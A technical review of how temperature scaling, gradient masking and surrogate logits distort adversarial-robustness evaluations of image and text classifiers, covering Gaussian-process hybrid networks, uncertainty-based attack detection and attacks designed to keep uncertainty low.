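The DLR loss in AutoAttack is −0.71 for logits of 500, 0 and −200, and also for logits of 5, 0 and −2. Scale doesn't affect FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-distance attack, either. Croce and Hein proved in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) that FAB returns the same image when the logits are multiplied by any positive number.

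Logits that are too small can also weaken an attack. They make all the probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient gives every wrong class about the same weight and the attack doesn't concentrate on the closest one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defence that appeared robust to ordinary PGD, and addresses the problem by multiplying the logits by ten before computing the gradient.

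An attacker can choose the temperature systematically. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied text classifiers, which an attacker fools by replacing words or altering characters. They either calibrated the temperature on ordinary labelled text or searched for the value at which an attack worked best. They then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original model. The table shows accuracy on film reviews under a word-substitution attack, using the better of the two methods:

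| Model | Original temperature | Temperature chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | – |
| Made overconfident by rescaling | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Made underconfident by rescaling | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarially trained with normalised gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% |

The last model had become overconfident as a side effect of normalising the gradients during training. Its adversarial training gave a real gain of about five points, not the apparent 44.

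The problem also affects attacks that don't use gradients. One of the four attacks that Raina and colleagues used relies only on the model's inputs and predictions, and it also did worse against the overconfident models. Examples transferred from an ordinary model lowered the measured robustness, but less than choosing the right temperature did. A failed black-box or transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness when a model's confidence is extreme.

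Training at a high temperature may still have a smaller, genuine benefit. Raina and colleagues trained the classifier at a temperature of 200 and calibrated it before each attack, which removes the masking. Accuracy under the same word-substitution attack rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. They suggest that a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart. That alone wouldn't explain the benefit, because multiplying all the logits by a constant has the same effect but doesn't move the decision boundary. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

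### The 2025 temperature study

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, reported much larger gains on images. They trained 50-layer residual networks from scratch at eight temperatures between 0.1 and 100, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer at the same temperatures. They then set τ to 1 and attacked each network with 20-step PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10:

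| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At τ = 100, PGD barely reduced accuracy. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, where the network kept 73.65% accuracy under PGD but only 22.83% under Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the transformer trained at τ = 100 kept 97.87% under PGD and 38.26% under Carlini–Wagner. For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at this budget in 2020, which used adversarial training, kept 59.53% under AutoAttack.

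Xuan and colleagues attribute the result to how the network learns. At a low temperature, each training step mainly separates the correct class from the closest wrong class, while at a high temperature it pushes the features away from all the wrong classes about equally. They found that the distances from each image's features to the weight vectors of the wrong classes became more alike as the temperature rose, up to a point. They argue that an untargeted attack cannot find a good direction when no wrong class is clearly the closest.

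Training at τ = 100 and attacking at τ = 1 attenuates the attack gradients. A gap of 500 is equivalent to a moderate gap of 5 during training, but it saturates the softmax at τ = 1. They also state that the gradients "are not attenuated" because the attacks use τ = 1, but their own later analysis says that the gradient is small in networks trained at high temperatures.

The sudden jump in the table also suggests masking. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax gradient becomes zero at a logit gap of roughly 100. If the gap divided by the training temperature is typically about 5, the actual gap is 50 at τ = 10 and 150 at τ = 30. PGD would then work at τ = 10 and fail at τ = 30, as it did. Between these temperatures, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose by less than four points. Xuan and colleagues also found that the logits before and after PGD were nearly identical at high temperatures,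 as expected if PGD received no gradient and hardly changed the image. Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack would test this directly, but all their attacks used τ = 1.

The Carlini–Wagner figures are more informative, but they probably overstate the robustness too. At τ = 1, accuracy was 19.19% under this attack and zero under PGD, so the Carlini–Wagner attack missed adversarial examples within the budget. It may also have missed some at τ = 100. The rise in accuracy from 19.19% to 37.32% could be a real benefit like the one Raina and colleagues found, or the attack may have worked less well on the larger logits.

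Xuan and colleagues concede that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also set aside DLR and FAB, on the grounds that these choose a target class themselves. But a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because it makes the classifier wrong. An attacker who only wants a mistake can try each of the nine wrong classes in turn, so the networks lack most of the robustness claimed for them.

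A preliminary experiment combined a high temperature with adversarial training, applying the temperature only to the loss on unaltered images and keeping τ = 1 for the adversarial ones. Accuracy under PGD was 42.63% at τ = 1, 40.95% at τ = 10 and 49.16% at τ = 70. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% at τ = 1 to 84.28% at τ = 70. This gain under PGD is more plausible, because very large logits would produce a large loss whenever an adversarial example succeeded during training. It still needs testing with an attack that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

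### White noise, kernel variance and length scale

For two classes, p_c is Φ(r), where r is the gap between the means divided by the gap's standard deviation. The gradient shrinks as exp(−r²/2), faster than the exp(−gap) of a softmax. Gradient masking in a hybrid network therefore comes from a high r, not from large latent values.

The table below shows how the kernel settings affect the ratio in an example with two classes and one inducing point. At that point, the leading class has a mean of 3, its rival has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.1. The image's features are one unit from the point, and β = 0.001. In the first row, the kernel variance and length scale are both 1 and there is no white noise. Each later row changes one of these settings. The gradient column shows how fast the leading class's probability falls as the features move further away.

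| Setting | Gap between means | Ratio r | Probability of the leading class | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.941 | 0.27 |
| White noise of variance 1 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.29 |
| Kernel variance 4 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.789 | 0.36 |
| Length scale 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.614 | 0.45 |
| Length scale 2 | 2.65 | 3.42 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

**White noise** adds the same variance to every latent value at every input, including inputs next to the training data. This stops the ratio from growing without limit as the model becomes more certain of its latent functions. In the earlier example with a gap of 3 and variances of 0.25, white noise of variance 1 lowers the leading class's probability from 0.999 to 0.97 and makes the gradient about 600 times larger. The larger gradient makes the model easier to attack with gradient-based methods, but with two classes its decisions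 stay the same.

How much the white noise softened the predictions of Bradshaw and colleagues' models depends on its final variance relative to the gaps between the latent means. In GPflow's example, where the trained kernel variance is about 136,000, noise of variance 1 would have almost no effect.

**Kernel variance** sets how uncertain the model is away from the inducing points. If the learned values at those points stay the same, kernel variance cancels out of the formula for the mean, so raising it lowers the ratio of the gaps between the means to the standard deviations without moving the means. A model with a large kernel variance can still be confident, because training may have widened the gaps in proportion to the standard deviations.

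**Length scale** changes both the means and the variances. A longer length scale extends the influence of each inducing point, so the gap stays large and the variance stays small further from the data. In the table, doubling it raises the probability to 0.999 and cuts the gradient by a factor of more than 80. An attacker who starts at this point has a much weaker gradient to follow, but the classifier may be no harder to fool.

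Unlike β or a softmax temperature, the length scale can also change the decision. Suppose an image is one unit from a single inducing point that favours class A and two units from each of three points that favour class B, and each class's score is the sum of its points' kernel values. With a length scale of 1, A wins by 0.61 to 0.41. With a length scale of 2, B wins by 1.82 to 0.88. Changing the length scale can therefore move the decision boundary closer to an image or further away. A later section covers experiments that measure the effect on robustness.

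A short length scale makes the model uncertain after a smaller shift in the features, but it has this effect on every image, including unaltered ones. With a length scale of 0.5, an unaltered test image whose features are one unit from the inducing point gets a probability of only 0.614. The feature extractor can also offset the length scale by changing how far apart it places the features.

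## The 2017 experiments on Gaussian-process hybrid networks

In their 2017 paper, Bradshaw and colleagues attacked their GPDNN hybrids with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and tested them on digits from sources other than MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that a shallow RBF network made its mistakes with low confidence, but had struggled to train accurate deep RBF networks. The GPDNN combined an RBF kernel with the accuracy of an ordinary deep network, so it was a natural candidate for the same tests.

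The attacks on MNIST involved three models: the small plain network, the small hybrid with the same convolutional layer design, and the deeper plain network. The deeper network was included to check whether the Gaussian process helped more than an ordinary improvement in architecture would. All the attacks were untargeted.

### FGSM on MNIST

For the hybrid, the loss in FGSM is the negative logarithm of the robustmax probability. As the allowed perturbation grew, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the small plain network's. Bradshaw and colleagues then tested the hybrid on the images they had made to fool the small plain network, and it did worse on these than on images made with its own gradients.

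The transfer attack did better than white-box FGSM, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples for the hybrid, which is a sign of gradient masking. The hybrid's error on the transferred images still rose more slowly than the plain network's, which fits the mixture of masking and real improvement that *Defense Through Diverse Directions* describes.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because these images were a white-box attack on the small plain network but only a transfer attack on the hybrid. The deeper plain network also faced a transfer attack, and its error rate and log likelihood were similar to the hybrid's. In this roughly equal comparison, the Gaussian process gave about as much protection as a few extra conventional layers. The hybrid had a clearer advantage in its uncertainty, because its predictive entropy rose under large perturbations towards the value for equal class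 probabilities, as expected from the theory for features far from the training data.

### Why one step may go the wrong way

Bradshaw and colleagues attribute the weak white-box result to the shape of the hybrid's decision regions. With a linear output layer, moving away from one of two classes always means moving towards the other. With an RBF kernel, a class can occupy an isolated region of feature space, and the shortest path out of that region may lead to an area with no data.

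The earlier example with one training image each of classes A and B, four length scales apart, shows how this can happen. Suppose an image's features are half a length scale from A's training image, on the side facing away from B. The probability of A falls if the features move further from B, and at first it rises if they move towards B. A one-step attack on the features therefore moves away from B:

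| Step | Probability of A | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | A |
| 3 length scales away from B | 0.502 | A |
| 3 length scales towards B | 0.277 | B |

The attack fails even though a step of slightly more than 2.5 length scales towards B would change the class. Taking many small steps from the same starting point wouldn't help, because the gradient keeps pointing away from B. PGD with random restarts could succeed, since some of its starting points would lie on B's side of A's training image, where the gradient points towards B.

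This explains why FGSM failed, but it is not evidence that the hybrid's images are far from the decision boundary. Athalye and colleagues also use the term masking for such cases, in which every operation is differentiable but following the gradient does not lead to the highest loss.

### FGSM on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues compared a plain network with two hybrids, one with β fixed at 0.001 and one with a learned β. They excluded test images that any of the models misclassified before the attack. This time FGSM also worked on the hybrids. The smallest budget in their closer comparison was about 0.004 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change of one brightness level out of 256. The common budget of 0.031 is eight times larger. They describe both the plain network and the hybrid as "very fragile" to such small changes.

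The hybrids still did somewhat better than the plain network. Their error rates rose more slowly, their log likelihoods fell less and their predictive entropies were higher. The version with the learned β did best.

The suggested reason for the difference from MNIST is that CIFAR-10 features may form less distinct clusters. If the classes lie close together in feature space, a step away from one is more likely to end in another class.

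Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between the plain network and the hybrid, in both directions, so the sign of masking seen on MNIST was absent. This doesn't rule out masking. Popovic and colleagues describe a defence based on random noise, Parametric Noise Injection, that showed none of the five usual signs of masking but was still vulnerable to an attack that averaged gradients over the noise. A hybrid has no such noise, but it hasn't been tested against a stronger attack at these budgets.

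### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Bradshaw and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test images from each dataset. For CIFAR-10, they chose images that both models classified correctly and used the hybrid with the learned β.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the plain networks | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra L2 distance for the hybrid when the attack succeeded | 0.529 | 0.071 |

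On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the extra distance on MNIST is halved to about 0.26. Carlini and Wagner needed average distances of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10 to reach the easiest wrong class on their own undefended networks. The extra distance is about a fifth of their figure on MNIST and two fifths on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 difference is tiny in absolute terms. A distance of 0.071 spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values changes each one by a third of a brightness level. For one photograph of an aeroplane, it took a distance of 0.19 to fool the plain network and 0.32 to fool the hybrid. For one of a deer, the distances were 0.04 and 0.08. Both changes to the deer photograph are hard to see.

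On MNIST, the attack also had to change most images more to fool the deeper plain network than to fool the small one, but less than to fool the hybrid.

The attack failed 381 times, although an image that would change the predicted class existed each time. The attack has no perturbation budget and only has to keep the pixels within their valid range. That range includes images of every other digit, nearly all of which the hybrid classifies correctly. Such failures are another sign of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

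The average distances exclude failed attacks, so they cover only 619 MNIST images and 793 CIFAR-10 images. The remaining images may have had no adversarial example nearby, or may have had one as close as those found for the other images.

### Surrogate logits and the floor under the robustmax

One possible cause of the failures is the surrogate logits that Bradshaw and colleagues computed from the robustmax probabilities. As described earlier, their differences are the ones that would give the same probabilities under a softmax, so the margin becomes

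f = log P(correct class) − log(highest other P)

With ten classes and β = 0.001, the robustmax logit margin can't exceed log(0.999 × 9/0.001) = log(8,991) ≈ 9.1, whereas an ordinary logit margin can grow without limit.

The table shows how the margin flattens when only one rival class has a realistic chance of winning. The gap is the difference between the two latent means, measured in standard deviations of that difference. The slope is the change in the margin for each additional standard deviation in the gap.

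| Gap | Margin if β were 0 | Margin with β = 0.001 | Slope with β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 9.1 | 0.00005 |

The attack has a strong gradient when the gap is three standard deviations, but at six the gradient is about 60,000 times smaller, even though the latent means still change normally with the features.

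The attack minimises ‖δ‖² + a·f, so the weight a is hard to choose when the margin is flat. If a is small, almost any change to the image increases the distance term by more than it reduces the margin term, and the search stays near the original image. If a is large enough to move the search away from that image, it becomes far too large once the features reach the steep part of the curve, and the distance term then has almost no effect.

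Carlini and Wagner met the same difficulty on ordinary networks when they compared seven possible objectives. For one based on cross-entropy, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. Three others used softmax probabilities directly. On an undefended MNIST network, with the method of keeping pixels in range that Bradshaw and colleagues later used, these three failed on 14% to 23% of images even for the easiest wrong class. They failed on 45% to 56% for a randomly chosen wrong class, while the logit-margin objective never failed in either case.

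A poor objective also exaggerated the distances. For the easiest wrong class, the average distance was 1.94 with the logit margin and between 4.5 and 5.0 with the three probability objectives. The search could therefore partly explain both the failures and the extra distance that the hybrids seemed to require.

On CIFAR-10, the learned β was about 0.04, which lowers the largest possible margin to log(216) ≈ 5.4. Before the attack, the hybrid's average log likelihood on the selected images was −0.05, close to the maximum of −0.04 that this β allows. The correct class therefore had the largest latent value with a probability of about 0.99 on average, and many attacks probably began on or near the flat part of the curve. Attacks failed less often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but this doesn't contradict that account, because the CIFAR-10 images may have started fewer standard deviations from the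 boundary.

Masked gradients plausibly caused many of the attack failures, but this is an inference from the formula, not a measurement on the original models. Some failures may reflect real robustness. An attacker could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the search using the latent means and variances and checking each result against the hybrid's actual prediction.

Bradshaw and colleagues warned that they had used the attack's default settings without tuning them. They hoped that converting the probabilities to logits would make the defaults suitable. An adapted copy of Carlini's code, *l2 attack*, has a default confidence of 0 and begins its search with a weight of 0.001.

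### Confidence on the successful examples

For the adversarial examples that succeeded, the hybrid's average log likelihood was −0.83 on MNIST and −0.94 on CIFAR-10, compared with −0.72 and −0.79 for the small plain network. A log likelihood of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 0.44 for the correct class, so neither model was confident in its mistakes.

The attack explains most of this, because with its confidence setting at 0 it stops at the decision boundary. The two leading classes have nearly equal probabilities there, about 0.5 each if the other classes have almost none. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, which is close to the figure for every model. The hybrid's slightly lower values could mean that other classes received some of the probability, or that the search went a little past the boundary.

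An attacker would have to require a larger margin to find out whether the hybrid can be confidently wrong. Carlini and Wagner included a setting for this, κ. With κ = 5, for example, the search must find an image on which the wrong class's logit is ahead by 5. The surrogate logits make this test unreliable as well. Against a hybrid with β = 0.001, an attack with κ = 10 would report failure on every image, because the margin can't exceed 9.1 even when the features are deep inside the wrong class's region.

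### Transfer of the Carlini–Wagner examples

Bradshaw and colleagues also checked whether examples made for one MNIST model fooled the others. The table gives the error rates:

| Images | Small plain network | Small hybrid | Deeper plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, full test set | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Made for the small plain network | 100% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Made for the small hybrid | 3.1% | 100% | 1.1% |
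| Made for the deeper plain network | 1.4% | 1.3% | 100% |

Few of the examples transferred between the two networks. Those made for the hybrid transferred slightly more often, perhaps because their perturbations were larger, but this was still only 3.1% of the 619 successful examples, or about 19 images. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid misclassified 1.2% of the examples made for the plain network, and the plain network misclassified 1.6% of those made for the hybrid.

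The plain networks resisted transfer attacks just as well, so these low rates are not evidence that the hybrid resists them. An example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary will usually remain on the correct side of another's. FGSM made larger changes on MNIST, and its examples did transfer to the hybrid. Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a defence must show that it stops examples from transferring, and they propose testing this with high-confidence examples. Nobody seems to have made such examples on a plain network and tried them on a GPDNN.

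### Digits from other sources

The domain-shift experiments tested unfamiliar images without an attacker. Bradshaw and colleagues trained four models on MNIST and, without any further training, tested them on three other collections of digits:

- ANOMNIST, 900 digits that one of the researchers drew in a style similar to MNIST;
- Semeion, 1,593 handwritten digits from 80 people, enlarged from 16 × 16 pixels and often reaching the edge of the image;
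- SVHN, 26,032 photographs of house numbers, reduced in size and converted to greyscale.

Each cell gives the accuracy followed by the average log likelihood. Equal probabilities for all ten classes would score −2.3.

| Test set | Small plain | Small hybrid | Deeper plain | Deeper hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANOMNIST | 78.1%, −1.125 | 83.1%, −0.818 | 88.9%, −0.456 | 86.7%, −0.864 |
| Semeion | 24.9%, −9.609 | 32.0%, −2.841 | 45.0%, −4.836 | 31.7%, −3.458 |
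| SVHN | 30.4%, −4.687 | 27.6%, −2.151 | 37.1%, −2.837 | 23.2%, −2.599 |

On Semeion and SVHN, the hybrids had better log likelihoods than the plain networks with the same convolutional layers. The largest difference was on Semeion, where the small hybrid scored −2.841 and the small plain network −9.609.

The robustmax floor accounts for only some of that difference. With β = 0.001, a hybrid can't score below −9.1 on any image, so its average could not have fallen as low as the plain network's. But a hybrid that was right on 32% of the Semeion images and fully confident on all of them would have scored about −6.2. The actual score was −2.841, so the hybrid must have been much less confident in many of its mistakes. The same calculation for SVHN gives −6.6, compared with an actual score of −2.151.

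The better log likelihoods did not always come with better accuracy. On SVHN, the small hybrid was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the small plain network. The deeper hybrid was less accurate than the deeper plain network on all three collections, by 13.3 points on Semeion and 13.9 on SVHN. On ANOMNIST, the collection most similar to MNIST, the deeper hybrid also had a worse log likelihood than the plain network. In three of the four tests on Semeion and SVHN, the hybrids had log likelihoods below −2.3, so they were still overconfident on average.

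A more accurate feature extractor didn't make the hybrid's uncertainty more reliable either. The deeper hybrid had lower log likelihoods than the small one on all three collections. This fits the earlier point that a Gaussian process can detect an unfamiliar image only if the extractor maps that image to unfamiliar features.

### Untested attacks and later work

The 2017 paper leaves out most of the attacks that researchers would now expect in a test of a defence:

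- PGD or another multi-step attack on the same loss, with random restarts;
- targeted attacks, including attempts to reach a wrong class with high confidence;
- a tuned Carlini–Wagner attack, or one that uses the latent means and variances;
- black-box attacks that query the hybrid directly.

The white-box attacks also covered only the smaller networks, not the 40-layer DenseNet hybrid. Bradshaw and colleagues chose a shallower network for the CIFAR-10 attacks to speed up the experiments. They did not compare against an adversarially trained network or measure how many attacked images a system would catch by rejecting high-entropy predictions.

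No later study appears to have repeated these attacks on a GPDNN or tried stronger ones. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), which examines attacks on Gaussian-process models themselves, cites the hybrid paper as one of only two earlier studies of uncertainty under adversarial examples.

Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, retrained GPDNNs but tested their calibration, not their resistance to attack. On CIFAR-100, with a residual network of about 150 layers, the GPDNN was underconfident, meaning its predictions were right more often than its probabilities implied. The hybrid that Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2016 was overconfident on the same task.

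Tran and colleagues also trained GPDNNs with dropout throughout the convolutional layers, and compared them with their own hybrid, which had a softmax and random features:

| Dataset and network | Error, GPDNN | Error, random-feature hybrid | Calibration error, GPDNN | Calibration error, random-feature hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shallow | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 17.2% | 17.2% | 0.012 | 0.012 |
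| CIFAR-10, deep | 19.0% | 11.1% | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 82.0% | 35.1% | 0.527 | 0.050 |

Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. With shallow networks, the two hybrids performed almost identically. On CIFAR-100, the GPDNN was only 18% accurate, so its calibration error of 0.527 must come mostly from overconfidence. Changing how the convolutional layers were trained turned an underconfident model into an overconfident one. The high error rate may reflect the same difficulty that Bradshaw and colleagues had when training a deep hybrid from random weights.

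In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained models on MNIST and tested them on NOT-MNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. The GPDNN was generally uncertain about the letters, which supports the 2017 results on unfamiliar digits. However, a GPDNN with a deeper network made low-entropy predictions for a large share of the letters, as did an ordinary network with recalibrated probabilities.

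Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya (2022) ran the closest later experiment with an attack, in *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification*, but used a different kind of hybrid, which combined two convolutional layers with a Gaussian process and a softmax. They ran FGSM on MNIST, plotted the variance of the output probabilities against the size of the perturbation, and proposed that a rise in variance could serve as an early warning of an attack. They did not report accuracy under FGSM. They computed the attack's gradients from the output of the convolutional network alone, so the attack was not designed to keep the Gaussian process's variance low.

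## Attacks that target the uncertainty estimate

A rise in variance under attack, like the one Javed and colleagues measured, is a useful warning only if the attacker can't avoid it. If a classifier refuses to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, an attacker needs an image that it misclassifies with confidence above that threshold. An attack that only changes the label may stop at the decision boundary, where the model is most uncertain, and the threshold will catch it. Tests that use such attacks are therefore weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who searches for a wrong label and low uncertainty together.

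The earlier example with one training image each of classes A and B, four length scales apart, illustrates the difference. The attacker starts at A's training image and moves its features towards B's. The table gives the distance needed, in length scales, for two confidence thresholds:

| Attacker's goal | Threshold 0.93 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model reject the correct answer | 1.0 | 0.7 |
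| Change the predicted class | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Make the model accept a wrong answer | 3.0 | 3.3 |

With a threshold of 0.93, the attacker can still get a wrong answer accepted, but has to move the features 50% farther. A stricter threshold makes this slightly harder, but also makes it easier to get correct answers rejected.

### Thresholds against attacks that ignore uncertainty

In 2017, *How Wrong Am I?* tested simple thresholds on Gaussian-process classifiers that worked directly on the input, with no neural network underneath. The paper hypothesised that adversarial examples would lie further from the training data than ordinary inputs and so have a higher latent variance. It rejected any input whose latent mean or variance fell outside the central 95% of the values measured on ordinary test data.

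They used four two-class tasks: spam, malware, and two pairs of MNIST digits. The attacks included a version of FGSM that follows the Gaussian process's own gradient, a method that changes a few features at a time, and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on neural networks. None of them tried to keep the uncertainty low. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected:

| Task | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Few features | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
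|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 44.6 | 100 | 96.6 | 0–0.2 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 82.2 | 29.8 | 0–0.2 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The thresholds worked well on spam and against large changes to the digits 1 and 9. On malware, the FGSM examples rarely fooled the classifier, so the thresholds had few misclassified examples to detect. On the digits 3 and 8, the average size of the latent mean was only about 10⁻⁸ even for unaltered images, compared with 3.5 for the digits 1 and 9. The classifier was therefore close to its prior everywhere, and an attack could hardly make it less certain.

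The Carlini–Wagner results are the most worrying because they show that an attack can evade this kind of filter without being designed to. The researchers made these examples without using the Gaussian process, but one set still reduced its accuracy to 53% on the digits 3 and 8 and to 57% on the digits 1 and 9. The thresholds rejected none of that set.

### High confidence and low uncertainty together

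Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made low uncertainty part of the attack. They looked for the smallest change δ to an input x that satisfies two conditions:

- the model's confidence in the wrong class is above 0.95;
- its uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at x.

They call the results high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty changes too abruptly for this to work well, so they ran the search on a Gaussian-process classifier, whose output is smoother. They trained the classifier on 750 examples for each of five two-class tasks: spam, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

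The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. Grosse and colleagues also ran it without the uncertainty condition. The table compares the average perturbation per feature:

| Task | High confidence only | High confidence, low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

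The HCLU perturbations for clothing averaged 0.019 for sandals and sneakers, and 0.194 for trousers and ankle boots. The second figure is large, but most of the altered inputs still looked like the originals.

Having to keep the uncertainty low made the attack almost no harder on the digits. The formula for a Gaussian-process classifier's confidence suggests why. With the cumulative normal likelihood, the confidence is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), so a confidence of 0.95 requires a latent mean of at least 1.64√(1 + σ²). The mean shrinks towards zero away from the training data, so it is large for the wrong class mainly near that class's training examples, where the variance is also low.

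The 100% success rate is weaker evidence of vulnerability than the small size of the perturbations, because the attack had no perturbation budget and could in principle have turned one digit into another. The classifiers were also much simpler than a GPDNN, with two classes, few training examples and no feature extractor.

Grosse and colleagues then found that the HCLU examples lowered the accuracy of a second Gaussian process trained on different data, an ordinary network and a Bayesian neural network. The Bayesian network was confident about many of the HCLU examples it misclassified, and its uncertainty on them was often low. On transferred Carlini–Wagner examples, its uncertainty was low when it was right and high when it was wrong. Matching the Gaussian process's confidence and uncertainty had therefore helped the attack fool a different kind of Bayesian model too.

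### Bayesian neural networks under attack

Feng and colleagues carried out a larger test on Bayesian neural networks. They compared four ways of finding the sets of weights over which such a network averages:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the most accurate, which they could run only on a network with about 100,000 weights;
- Monte Carlo dropout (MCD);
- parameter-space variational inference (PSVI), which fits a simple distribution to the weights;
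- function-space variational inference (FSVI), which fits the functions that the weights produce.

The attack budget ε was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps, each using a gradient computed through the average prediction of ten sampled networks. A second attack, PGD+, started from the result of those 40 steps and took 40 more to reduce the uncertainty while staying within the same budget.

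To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack changes the label, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. The results for a four-layer network on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, FGSM | Detection, PGD | Detection, PGD+ |
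|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MCD | 10.2% | 0.5% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| PSVI | 2.6% | 0.6% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| FSVI | 41.9% | 0.6% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | – | – | – |

Under PGD, the Bayesian networks were no more accurate than the ordinary one. This was also true of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian versions kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy and the ordinary version kept 4.7%. Detection scores under PGD+ on CIFAR-10 were about 20%, so a system that rejected uncertain images would mostly have rejected clean ones. HMC was a partial exception, since its detection score stayed above that of random rejection on MNIST, though it fell to 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

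Detection seemed to work well against FGSM, but that result alone would have been misleading, because PGD fooled most of the detectors without targeting uncertainty. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which moves the image further into the wrong class's region. The Carlini–Wagner examples of Bradshaw and colleagues lay near the decision boundary, so the GPDNN's low confidence on them is weak evidence that it would be uncertain under PGD.

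*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports the same effect on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. With perturbations of at most only 1/255, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack each lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy on most of 16 datasets. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), however, uncertainty rose under both FGSM and PGD, but neither attack was designed to keep it low.

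An attacker can also perturb unfamiliar images to make a network less uncertain about them. When Feng and colleagues did this to clothing images shown to networks trained on MNIST, the average detection score fell from about 84% to 47% for HMC and to 15–20% for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it fell from 78–81% to about 15%.

### Coding errors behind earlier claims

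Several earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attack. Feng and colleagues examined the published code for four of them and found errors in all four.

All the code mistakenly applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through a softmax, but standard attack software is written for logits and applies the softmax again. With ten classes, a probability of 1 then becomes e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23. This makes the class probabilities more uniform and weakens the attack. A robustmax layer also outputs probabilities, so the same mistake would affect tests of a GPDNN.

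Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had also computed the attack gradient by averaging the gradients of the sampled networks instead of differentiating the average prediction. Their networks had such large logits that many of the gradients were exactly zero. Feng and colleagues corrected the calculation and divided the logits by 100 during the attack. Under PGD on MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%, and the PSVI network's fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

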